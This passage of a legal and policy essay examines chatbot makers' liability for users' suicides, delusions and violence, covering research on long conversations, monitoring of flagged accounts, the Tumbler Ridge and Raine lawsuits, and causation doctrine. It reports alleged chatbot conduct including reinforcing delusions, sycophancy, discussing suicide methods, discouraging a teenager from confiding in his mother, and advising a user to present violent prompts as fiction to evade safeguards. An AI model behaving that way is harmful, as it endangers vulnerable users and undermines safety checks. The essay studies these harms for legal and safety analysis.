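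Nicholls and colleagues measured the effect of conversation length by giving five models the same prompts with no history, with 50 turns of a conversation that reinforced a user's delusion, and with all 116 turns. Human raters rated each answer's risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier, and Grok 4.1 Fast was already risky with no history. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded more safely as the conversation grew, often by stating that earlier answers had been wrong.

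The history in that experiment came from a single conversation between a researcher and GPT-5. Moore and colleagues instead took 589 excerpts from the real conversations of 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and asked newer models to write the next reply in each. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages of history. The length of the history seemed to matter even after the researchers controlled for how often the original chatbot had already behaved badly. But extra length had no clear effect on sycophancy or on active help with harm.

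A chatbot can also detect a user's distress and still fail to direct them to help. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) simulated 4,200 conversations with six models, matching each delusional user with one who was equally distressed but had no delusion. In the final phase, when users spoke of harming themselves or others, the small open model OLMo-3-7B directed users to help at least once in 66% of the conversations without delusions but only 22% of those with them. When asked to rate the user's distress, it gave similar ratings in both. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't have this problem. A developer that tested OLMo-3-7B only for distress, or only for delusions, might not have found the problem.

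A model can also intervene too early. Sterna and colleagues sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who slowly became psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested on day 3 that he stop talking to it, which the researchers considered premature. GPT-4o didn't describe his condition in clinical terms until day 22, and four models never did. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem consistently from day 21 but never told him to stop talking to it. The researchers count that as a failure to protect him, though clinicians could reasonably disagree, since a chatbot can urge someone to get help without ending the conversation.

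The decline is therefore real in some models but not inevitable. The evidence is limited because replayed and simulated users can't react as real people do, and most of these tests left out memory. Still, short tests can't replace long ones. Since September 2025, developers have had a free starting point in *The Psychogenic Machine* (Yeung et al., 2025), which provides 16 scenarios of 12 turns each, with scores for confirming delusions, enabling harm and offering help. Graders also need to consider whole conversations, because replies that look harmless one at a time can add up to reinforcement, as *AI Psychosis* (2026) points out.

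### The dispute over GPT-4o's testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In the Raine complaint, Edelson PC alleges that Sam Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The complaint quotes an unnamed employee: "We basically failed at the process."

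An OpenAI spokesperson told *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that the company hadn't cut corners on safety, although GPT-4o's launch had been stressful for staff. The model's system card, published that August, reported that more than 100 outside red-teamers had worked with versions of it starting in early March. OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT encouraged Adam Raine to seek help, according to Diplo's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*.

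Both accounts could be partly true, since outside testers may have started in March while other evaluations waited until the last week. The team that described its work as "squeezed" assesses catastrophic risks, so its complaints are weak evidence about the tests on suicide. If staff asked for more time and Altman refused for commercial reasons, that would be good evidence of carelessness, but Nora's lawyers would still want to know what the extra weeks would have been for. A company can run thousands of simulated conversations in a week, but it can't do much in that time about a serious fault that it finds.

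What OpenAI tested probably matters more than how long it spent testing. According to the complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions but only 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several turns. The family infers that the company relied almost entirely on single prompts before the launch, which is plausible but not certain. The later test may also have used harder requests, so conversation length may not explain the whole gap.

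Nicholls and colleagues' result supports the family's argument because they tested the original May 2024 version of GPT-4o. A test with a long delusional conversation history would probably have exposed the problem before release. But the researchers designed their test after the 2025 cases, when they knew what to look for. In May 2024 a developer had less reason to think of such a test, although research published that spring had shown that attackers could wear down a model's safeguards over many turns.

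The case against OpenAI is therefore stronger for the months after the launch. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI in October 2024, almost six months before Adam Raine's death. In that time, OpenAI could have run a proper multi-turn test on its model, which it was still updating. Its August 2025 post said it had "learned over time" about the weakness, and the date it learned of it could matter more than the length of the testing in May.

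### How much testing is enough

A reasonable testing programme for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would cover every step from listing possible harms to deciding whether to release, involve clinicians, and set limits in advance. It would test the product in the form users will get, with single questions at every level of risk and conversations of several hundred messages. It would measure unnecessary refusals as well as dangerous answers. The company should run tens of thousands of varied conversations to test for the most serious failures, but a few hundred may be enough for lesser ones.

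The number of users matters because a test costs the same however many people it protects. If a large developer has several million users at risk, 30,000 test conversations at $1 each would cost it less than a cent per user at risk. The maker of a wellness app with 2,000 users can't spend that much, and could reasonably rely on the developer's results for the model. It should still run a few hundred conversations of its own, because its system prompt could undo the behavior the developer tested for. Its users' distress is a reason to test more than the maker of an invoicing app would.

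Developers also have to decide when to test again. The sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 was one of many routine changes, and Kirgis and colleagues saw the behaviour of one API version reverse within two months. Repeating every test for every change would delay useful corrections, so the effort should depend on what has changed:

| Change | Reasonable retest |
| --- | --- |
| New model, or more training of the current one | All harm evaluations, including long conversations, with red-teaming and expert review for major changes |
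| New system prompt, filter or memory feature | Standard harm evaluations on the product, plus long conversations if the change affects them |
| New group of users, such as teenagers | New test conversations written for that group |
| Report of a new kind of harm | A targeted test of the current model, even if nothing has changed |

A retest has to be large enough to detect a difference between versions. If the old version gives dangerous answers in 1% of test conversations and the new one in 2%, the company needs about 2,300 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With 200 each, it would usually miss the change.

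Some failures are too rare for these tests to detect. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in a million conversations, a developer would need three million independent trials that closely resembled real use and produced no failures. Few developers could write that many realistic conversations, so a careful one would first release the model to a small share of users and look for failures its tests had missed.

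## Monitoring use and acting on signs of danger

A developer that first releases a model to a small share of users protects everyone else only if it watches what happens and acts on it. Courts have long expected manufacturers to do something similar. In the early 1950s, General Motors learned that the power brakes on some new Buicks could fail. It sent repair kits to dealers but told the owners nothing. At one garage, a mechanic forgot that a customer's brakes weren't working and drove the car into a colleague. The Michigan Supreme Court held in *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959) that the company should have warned the owners.

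Section 10 of the third Restatement's volume on product liability turns this into a general post-sale duty to warn. Roughly, the duty applies when a seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, the risk is serious enough to justify the effort of warning, and the seller can identify and effectively reach the people who need a warning and probably don't know of the risk. A carmaker may struggle to reach its customers, because cars change hands and letters go unread. A chatbot company has an account for most of its users and can put a warning on their screens the same day.

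The Restatement is more lenient about recalls. Under section 11, a seller has a duty of care over a recall only if the government orders one or the seller starts one voluntarily. California also lets jurors find a manufacturer negligent for failing to recall or retrofit a dangerous product. One reason for the Restatement's leniency is the cost of tracking down thousands of machines in other people's hands. That reason hardly applies to a hosted model, which never leaves the developer's control. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o in April 2025.

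Nora may not need either rule. The company gave her new answers every night for six weeks, so a court could apply the ordinary duty of care to each day it kept serving her. That makes the company more like a swimming pool's operator, who has to watch the swimmers, than its builder.

### From a flag to a response

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with automated tools, including classifiers and models that reason about what a user has written. These tools have to assess messages together because, as OpenAI acknowledges, a message that seems harmless alone may be worrying as part of a pattern across several conversations. Nora's factual question presents this difficulty.

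Trained staff then read the flagged messages in context. They can dismiss the flag, find that the user has broken the rules, or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. Nora's company failed at this step, leaving her flag unread for three weeks. A company with more flags than its reviewers can read has to rank them, and a careful one would also track how long the most urgent flags wait.

What happens next should depend on how serious the danger is and who is in danger. The table gives one reasonable arrangement.

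| Response | When it fits | Cost of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis line and encouragement to seek help | Any sign of suicidal thoughts | Slight annoyance |
| More cautious answers, or a safer model | Distress or delusion that persists | Some useful answers lost |
| Limits on features or session length | Long conversations that seem to be making things worse | Loss of a tool the user relies on |
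| Message to a parent or chosen contact | A reviewer confirms a serious concern | A private matter disclosed, perhaps to the wrong person |
| Suspension | Use of the chatbot to plan harm | Loss of the account, or a move to another chatbot |
| Police or emergency services | Credible and immediate danger to life | A frightening and possibly dangerous visit |

The first two steps can follow a flag automatically, since they impose little burden and don't require a stranger to read the conversation. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it would start sending some sensitive conversations to slower reasoning models, which it considered better at following its safety rules. The later steps need a human decision, and suspended users should be able to appeal, as OpenAI allows.

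Suspending an account is a poor response to a user in despair. Suspension takes a tool away from someone planning an attack, but it would have taken away what Nora confided in, with no guarantee that she would turn to a person instead. The company would have done better to move her to a more cautious model in the third week and have a reviewer follow what happened.

After a serious injury, the developer should preserve the conversation, find the first signal that its system or staff missed, and search for other users with the same pattern. It can then build a new test from what it finds. A change to the system prompt may reduce the danger within hours, while retraining takes longer. If neither works, the developer may have to withdraw the model.

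Withdrawing a model can be unpopular. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but so many users objected that it restored the old model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Withdrawal hurt users who were attached to the model, and their attachment was perhaps also a symptom of the problem. Restoring the model was legally a new decision, which OpenAI made after the press reports about delusions.

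### Thirty-eight flags in *Gavalas v. Google*

On 4 March 2026 the father of Jonathan Gavalas sued Google over his son's suicide. He alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini formed what amounted to a romantic relationship with his son and encouraged him to kill himself so that the two could "be together". *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) highlights another allegation, that Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but Google never restricted or suspended it, even after Gavalas uploaded pictures of knives and a video in which he wept and told Gemini that he loved it. When the suit began, Google said that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

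Thirty-eight flags in five weeks is a lot, but their significance depends on what triggered them. "Sensitive content" could cover sex as well as suicide, and the father describes a romance. A crime novelist might also collect that many flags. Still, repeated flags on one account are much less likely to be accidental than a single flag, and reading a few of the messages would have distinguished Gavalas from a novelist. If any of the flags concerned self-harm, an account flagged more than once a day should have gone to a reviewer.

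Google's answer partly helps it, because crisis referrals are a sensible first response. But if Gemini gave them many times, the system had detected the danger each time, and Google would have to explain why it kept repeating a step that wasn't working. Google might reply that a reviewer did look, or that suspending a man so attached to the chatbot could have made things worse. The second reply would be a fair objection to suspending him, but not to using a more cautious model.

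### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was eighteen, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at a school before killing herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

The company's automated system had flagged the account in June 2025, and reviewers examined it. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, told the Canadian government that the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for telling the police. OpenAI therefore banned Van Rootselaar but didn't report her. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting, when her name became public.

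Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that thirty more people who had been at the school sued on 2 September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that public relations leadership overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the head of public relations had no part in the original decision and that it was "completely untrue" that the department played a role. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia announced its own suit in California later that month.

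In an amended complaint of 8 December, Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, alleges that OpenAI rejected the recommendation twice and that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent prompts as fiction to get around its safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), he says ChatGPT sent its last message on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

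OpenAI had already asked the court in September to dismiss the cases on the ground that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). In its December motion, it also disputes the claims themselves. OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*). It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says that ChatGPT declined more than 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times, and that more than 10,000 messages contained no reference to the school or to any plaintiff. OpenAI denies that Altman was involved in the referral decision or that concern for the company's image or valuation influenced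 that decision. The hearing is due on 11 February 2027.

The refusals suggest that the safeguards often worked, which is relevant to the claim that ChatGPT helped her. But what ChatGPT wrote when it didn't refuse matters more, since one useful answer about an attack could outweigh many refusals. The refusals also make it harder to say that nothing stood out. If many of them came from the second account, OpenAI would have to explain how its model could refuse one person so often without her coming to a reviewer's attention.

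The decision not to call the police in June 2025 is easier to defend, at least on OpenAI's account. Its staff read the messages, applied a threshold and banned the user. Reasonable people can apply a sensible threshold and still make the wrong decision. The decision would be much harder to defend if the plaintiffs proved that trained investigators had judged the threat credible and executives had overruled them to avoid bad publicity.

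According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had worked with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria, and would refer the same account today. If the looser criteria were already in force before February, OpenAI could have reviewed the accounts it had recently banned for violence. That would have meant rereading a limited set of conversations that staff had already found alarming, which seems more reasonable to ask than perfect judgement in June.

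### *Tarasoff* and a duty for AI companies

The psychotherapist's duty that OpenAI rejects comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians thought he needed to be confined and notified the campus police. The police found him rational and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

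The California Supreme Court first described the therapists' obligation as a duty to warn, but on rehearing in 1976 it chose a broader duty to protect. A therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. California put the rule into a statute in 1985. Since a 2013 amendment, therapists can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 permit therapists to do so, and four recognise neither.

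Lior thinks courts should consider a similar but narrow duty for AI companies, covering conversations that their automated systems had flagged as dangerous. A company that learned of a serious risk might have to restrict the user, contact someone the user had named or, in an extreme case, alert the police. One advantage is that courts could examine what people at the company did with a warning, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a product or why a model wrote a particular sentence.

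Whether the analogy holds depends on what justifies the therapist's duty. If the duty rests on clinical skill, OpenAI's argument is strong, because its reviewers aren't treating anyone. But a therapist also has private knowledge of the danger and some ability to reduce it. A chatbot company may have both, and its records of what a user said are much fuller than a therapist's notes. That seems enough to justify some duty, though not one that requires a therapist's judgement.

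The plaintiffs argue both that OpenAI had a duty to warn and that ChatGPT helped Van Rootselaar plan the attack. If ChatGPT did help, OpenAI contributed to the danger, and the ordinary rule about risky conduct could apply without *Tarasoff*. A finding that OpenAI had no duty to call the police wouldn't settle the second claim.

### The case against a duty to warn

Lior concedes that even trained therapists predict violence badly. The rarity of attacks makes prediction harder still, as it does for suicide risk detectors. Suppose 100 of 800 million users will carry out a serious attack this year. A system that flags 90 of them and one in every 10,000 other users will flag about 80,000 innocent people, nearly 900 for each attacker it flags.

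Human reviewers can remove most of those false alarms, but a company that might have to pay for every attack it failed to report would be tempted to report whenever in doubt. The duty should therefore concern how carefully staff handled the warning. A company that read the messages promptly and applied sensible written criteria should be able to win in court even if its prediction proved wrong.

Privacy is the most serious objection. Lior argues that a duty is easier to impose on chatbot companies than on therapists because users have a weaker legal claim to confidentiality. That may be right about the law, but people tell chatbots about affairs, addictions and violent fantasies partly because they assume no one will act on them. If they expect a police visit, some will stop talking, including people the chatbot might have calmed down. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, thinks lowering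 the threshold for police reports in response to Tumbler Ridge would be a mistake. Geist would rather companies followed common standards and published annual totals of what they disclose.

Existing privacy law gives a company little excuse for silence in a real emergency. The Stored Communications Act, a federal statute that limits when some online services may disclose users' messages, already has an exception for emergencies that threaten life. OpenAI's policy on official requests has a similar one: OpenAI will disclose data without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious physical injury. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found on 3 December that OpenAI hadn't shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT at all. (Corley was deciding whether to seal the chat logs, and allowed only narrow redactions.)

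A law that forced companies to search for threats could also raise a Fourth Amendment problem. The amendment restricts government searches, and a private company that searches because the government requires it may count as the government's agent. A duty to act carefully on flags the company already has is less open to that challenge.

A developer may also not know whom to warn. Poddar's therapists knew who his intended victim was, but in 1980 the California Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a dangerous young offender. He had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and then did. Courts elsewhere have sometimes required only that the danger be foreseeable. OpenAI's point about the 10,000 messages would help its case under the California approach. It is less convincing as a reason for not calling the police, who could have visited Van Rootselaar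 without knowing whom she might attack.

A California woman's suit, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), is closer to *Tarasoff* on this point. She alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her stalker's delusions and that OpenAI had once deactivated his account after flagging it for activity involving mass-casualty weapons. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says that OpenAI neither warned the people named in his chats nor cut him off. Her first claim is negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. The rule fits a hosted chatbot rather well, because the company can cut off a user's access at any time.

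A duty that depends on knowledge could also encourage companies not to look for signs of danger. In the Florida State University litigation, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company with no classifiers could make that argument in every case. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, and they should, since a reasonable developer now knows that some users will be in danger.

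A duty to report illegal material evidently doesn't always stop a company from looking for it. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they know of it but doesn't require them to search for it. But OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026. However, software can match a known illegal image far more reliably than a reviewer can judge a threat, and a company gains little by claiming not to have noticed such images.

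### When the user is the one in danger

The Tumbler Ridge case concerns harm to other people, so a ruling for OpenAI wouldn't settle what the company owed a suicidal user. In some ways the user's claim is stronger, because the company deals with the user directly, its chatbot may have made the danger worse, and it's clear who is at risk. In the suit over Zane Shamblin's death, which McGuireWoods summarise, the family relies on what OpenAI knew, alleging that it had accumulated extensive data about his suicidal thoughts.

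The argument for telling a third party is weaker, though. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court held that a psychiatrist had no *Tarasoff* duty to warn the parents of a suicidal patient, because the need for confidentiality outweighed the benefit of a warning when the patient threatened only herself. The court still accepted that a psychiatrist must treat such a patient with care. If a court applied this reasoning to chatbots, the company's main duty to Nora would be to change how it responded to her, and calling her sister would come much later, if at all.

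OpenAI drew a similar line in 2025. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that threats to others could go to human reviewers and, in extreme cases, to the police. Breezy Scroll reports that the company wouldn't refer self-harm conversations to anyone outside it. Not calling the police is defensible, since OpenAI estimates that more than a million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning, and officers at the door could endanger some of them. But ruling out contact with anyone else was too broad for children and for adults who would have welcomed a call from a friend.

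Van Rootselaar was a user too, and she also died. Reviewers assessing whether a user might attack others should therefore also consider what would help that user, since a ban only determines who may use the company's product.

### New safeguards and the evidence for them

OpenAI introduced parental controls in autumn 2025. Parents can link their account to their teenager's and adjust the teenager's settings, but can't read the conversations. If an automated system and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress, the parent may get an alert with only the information needed to help.

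OpenAI then added age prediction to ChatGPT in January 2026. A model uses behaviour and account details to estimate whether a user is under eighteen, and ChatGPT applies stricter settings if it estimates that they are. Adults misjudged as minors can prove their age, for example with a selfie. Age prediction protects children who lie about their age or have no linked parent, but it somewhat reduces adults' privacy. In November 2025, Character Technologies had imposed a blanket ban on open-ended conversations between under-eighteens and its Characters.

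OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a voluntary alert for adult users in May. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Specially trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up and suggests a check-in, but includes none of the chat. This design deals with most of the privacy objection, because the user chooses the contact in advance and can remove them at any time.

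The company also made its criteria for calling the police more flexible, so reviewers no longer expect a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. In May, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that employees had warned about failures to report violence, according to AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026). On 30 October OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the company is restricting information about past mass attacks for everyone. OpenAI is also working on stricter limits on information that could be misused for users it predicts are under eighteen, even if they show no signs of violent intent.

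There is little evidence about how well any of this works. The 200 referrals came without a breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many involved a real threat or how many dangerous users the reviewers missed. The Trusted Contact announcement sets a target for review times but reports no results, and Common Sense Media found that some protections for teenagers didn't work as intended.

OpenAI says in its motion that after ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar a series of safer replies in autumn 2025, she complained about the updates and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. If so, the new safeguards made ChatGPT less useful to her, but they may only have sent her to a competitor.

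The idea behind Trusted Contact has some clinical support. In an American trial, suicidal teenagers in hospital named adults who would support them after they left. Cheryl King and colleagues reported in 2019 that 2 of these teenagers died over the next 11 to 14 years, compared with 13 in a control group of about the same size. But staff trained those adults and phoned them every week for three months, which is much more support than one text message provides.

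A voluntary alert also misses people who never set it up, and the most isolated users may have nobody to name as a contact. Nora had a sister but believed herself a burden to her, so she might well have left the setting blank. The safeguard that mattered for her was a reviewer who read the flag in the third week.

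## Causation, user misuse and warnings

Even if a jury agrees that the company should have read the flag in the third week, Nora can still lose. She has to show that reading it would probably have prevented her injury, and that the law should hold the company responsible for harm she did to herself. If she blames the chatbot's warmth and flattery, she may also need evidence that they can cause this kind of injury at all. The company will also argue that she misused the chatbot and ignored its warnings.

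### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Courts test factual causation by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. In *Saelzer v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), several men attacked Marianne Saelzer while she was delivering a package to a California apartment complex. The owners knew about crime there and had left security gates broken. Saelzer lost because she couldn't show that her attackers had come through a broken gate, since they might have been tenants with keys.

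Nora has a similar difficulty. Her experts can probably show that a reviewer would have moved her to a more cautious model, but it is harder to show what she would have done next. She needs to prove only that she would more likely than not have avoided injury if the company had taken care. Even that standard is hard to meet when a safeguard works only some of the time. If reviewing flags promptly would prevent 30 of every 100 attempts by users like Nora, a company that leaves its flags unread causes 30 injuries. But each of the 100 plaintiffs has only a 30% chance of being one of the 30, so all of them lose. Some states allow recovery for a lost chance, which would give each plaintiff 30% of her damages, but they mostly limit that rule to medical malpractice.

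The company's carelessness doesn't have to be the only cause of the harm. California jurors ask whether it was a "substantial factor", meaning more than a remote or trivial one. Hastening a death also counts as causing it.

### The logs in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents have far better evidence than Saelzer had, because the logs preserve what their son and ChatGPT wrote to each other. In the complaint, Edelson PC allege that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, was confiding in it by late autumn, and told it in December that he found the possibility of suicide calming. They also allege that it gave him information about methods from January, and that between 22 March and 4 April 2025 he told it about four suicide attempts.

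After the third, he wrote that he wanted to leave evidence of his plan in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to. It also told him it was wise, for now, to avoid opening up to his mother about his pain. On 10 April it offered to help him write a farewell letter. Early the next morning it commented on his preparations, and he died within hours.

The complaint makes seven claims. Two are for strict liability and two for negligence, with one of each covering the design and the other the failure to warn. A fifth alleges unfair business practices. The last two are a wrongful death claim, which compensates the family for their own loss, and a survival action, which lets them pursue the claims Adam would have had.

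OpenAI answered in November 2025 that, on a full reading of the logs, Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI also said Adam had described being ignored when he reached out to people he trusted. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context.

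Both sides can use much of the same material.

| In the logs | For the family | For OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 100 referrals to help | The system recognised the danger and carried on | ChatGPT repeatedly pointed him to people who could help |
| Suicidal thoughts since about age 11 | He had lived with them for years before he used ChatGPT | The danger came from somewhere else |
| His statement that he was "building a character" | ChatGPT had already offered to help if he was asking as a writer | He deliberately got round a safeguard |
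| His attempt to make his mother notice an injury | He wanted someone to stop him | People around him missed the signs too |
| His plan to die on 1 August | The April conversations may have brought his death forward | He had formed the intention already |

The strength of the family's case on causation depends on which failure they rely on. OpenAI can argue that Adam would have found information about methods elsewhere. That argument is fair for general facts but much weaker for comments on his own preparations, which a search engine doesn't provide.

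The reply about leaving evidence in Adam's room seems to me the family's best argument, because he had himself proposed a way to be stopped. OpenAI could say that his family might have missed that evidence too, but jurors could reasonably conclude that it would have been much harder to miss than a mark he hoped his mother would see.

His history of suicidal thoughts doesn't defeat the claim either. Under the "eggshell skull" rule, a careless defendant can't escape liability by showing that a sturdier person would have survived. OpenAI would have to persuade jurors that he would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT. Most people who have suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide, so years of such thoughts are good evidence that he was at risk but weak evidence that he would have died then anyway.

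### Whether chatbots can cause this kind of harm

In cases about drugs and chemicals, courts also ask about general causation, which is whether the product can cause the plaintiff's kind of injury in anyone. How much this matters for a chatbot depends on the allegation. No research is needed to show that instructions can help someone carry out a plan, but an allegation that months of warmth and agreement made a user dependent or suicidal is harder to accept without it.

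In the best-known experiment, a team from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

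The design differences had small effects. On a five-point scale, voice users ended up 0.07 to 0.11 points less emotionally dependent than text users, after adjustment for time spent. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier on a four-point scale than those who chose their own. These comparisons are imperfect because the voice modes led people to talk for longer, and adjusting for something the experiment changed can distort the result.

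Plaintiffs will quote the finding that heavier users ended the study lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less. But Fang and colleagues didn't assign anyone to heavy use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who had a bad month may have turned to the chatbot because of it. Participants on average became slightly less lonely, but the researchers can't attribute this to ChatGPT because they had no group without a chatbot.

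The study provides very little evidence about someone in Adam's position. Its participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. According to the Raine complaint, Adam's use had reached 3.7 hours a day by March 2025, about 40 times the average and eight times the maximum. The four main outcomes did not include suicidal thinking or delusion. The sample was also much too small to detect an effect on deaths. At the US suicide rate, about 0.01 suicides would be expected among 981 people in four weeks, so even if a chatbot made suicide ten times as likely, there would probably be no suicides in the sample.

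A trial by Michael Heinz and colleagues, also published in 2025, did recruit people with mental health problems. They gave about half of 210 adults a chatbot built for therapy and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell considerably more in the chatbot group. This is evidence that a chatbot can help, which matters if a court is weighing the downsides of refusals. But staff supervised the conversations and the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, so it doesn't show that a general-purpose model is safe for suicidal people to use unsupervised.

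Patient records describe people more like those in the lawsuits. Østergaard, the psychiatrist who raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions in 2023, and his colleagues later searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. They found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often worse delusions. Clinicians rarely ask about chatbots, so the true number may be much higher. But a patient who is becoming delusional will bring the delusion to whatever he talks to, and the records can't show whether he would have got worse without the chatbot.

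What a plaintiff would ideally have is a relative risk (RR), the rate of harm among people exposed to the careless design divided by the rate among similar people who weren't. With some simplifying assumptions, the chance that the design caused a particular exposed person's injury is:

(RR − 1) ÷ RR

If the design raised suicide attempts among at-risk users from 2 to 3 per 1,000, the relative risk would be 1.5, and the chance that the design caused any one attempt would be a third. That chance exceeds one half only when the risk more than doubles. A federal appeals court applied that threshold in 1995 to claims that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. No study of these kinds gives a relative risk for suicide.

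Raw totals can't show whether ChatGPT caused harm. The Raine complaint quotes Sam Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. That is roughly the number of weekly suicides worldwide multiplied by the share of people who use ChatGPT, so the figure would be about the same if ChatGPT harmed nobody.

Evidence about an individual user can partly substitute for population-level evidence of causation. A patient who took Bendectin had no record of what the drug did inside her, whereas a chat log shows each message and the reply that came before it. If a user was planning to confide in his mother and dropped the idea after one answer, jurors can assess that answer's influence as they would a human adviser's. They would find it much harder to judge causation from a log that shows only a slow decline alongside heavy use.

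### Suicide as a break in the chain

A factual cause of harm is not always a legal, or proximate, cause. Courts long treated suicide as an independent act that relieved everyone else of liability. Charles Scheffer was hurt in a railway collision and killed himself eight months later. In 1881 the US Supreme Court held that the railway didn't have to pay for his death.

The rule has exceptions. A hospital or jail that has taken charge of someone at risk can be liable, since preventing suicide is part of its job. *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appellate decision, adds two more. A defendant who negligently causes a mental condition that leaves the victim unable to resist a suicidal impulse is liable for the suicide. A defendant who intentionally causes serious mental distress is liable if the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, whether or not the victim could have resisted.

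OpenAI has an argument under *Tate* because Adam discussed his plans for months and set a date. His parents would answer that a sixteen-year-old who had made four attempts in two weeks couldn't control the impulse. They would also have to connect that condition to ChatGPT, and his earlier history would help OpenAI most on that point.

The third Restatement limits liability to harm from the risks that made the conduct careless, which is a simpler test and a better one for these cases. The main reason not to discuss methods with a suicidal user is that he may use one, so his suicide can't relieve the developer of liability. Scheffer's railway was different because the danger of careless train driving is a collision. The old rule still makes sense when the connection is remote, as when a user grew somewhat lonelier with a chatbot and killed himself a year later after losing his job.

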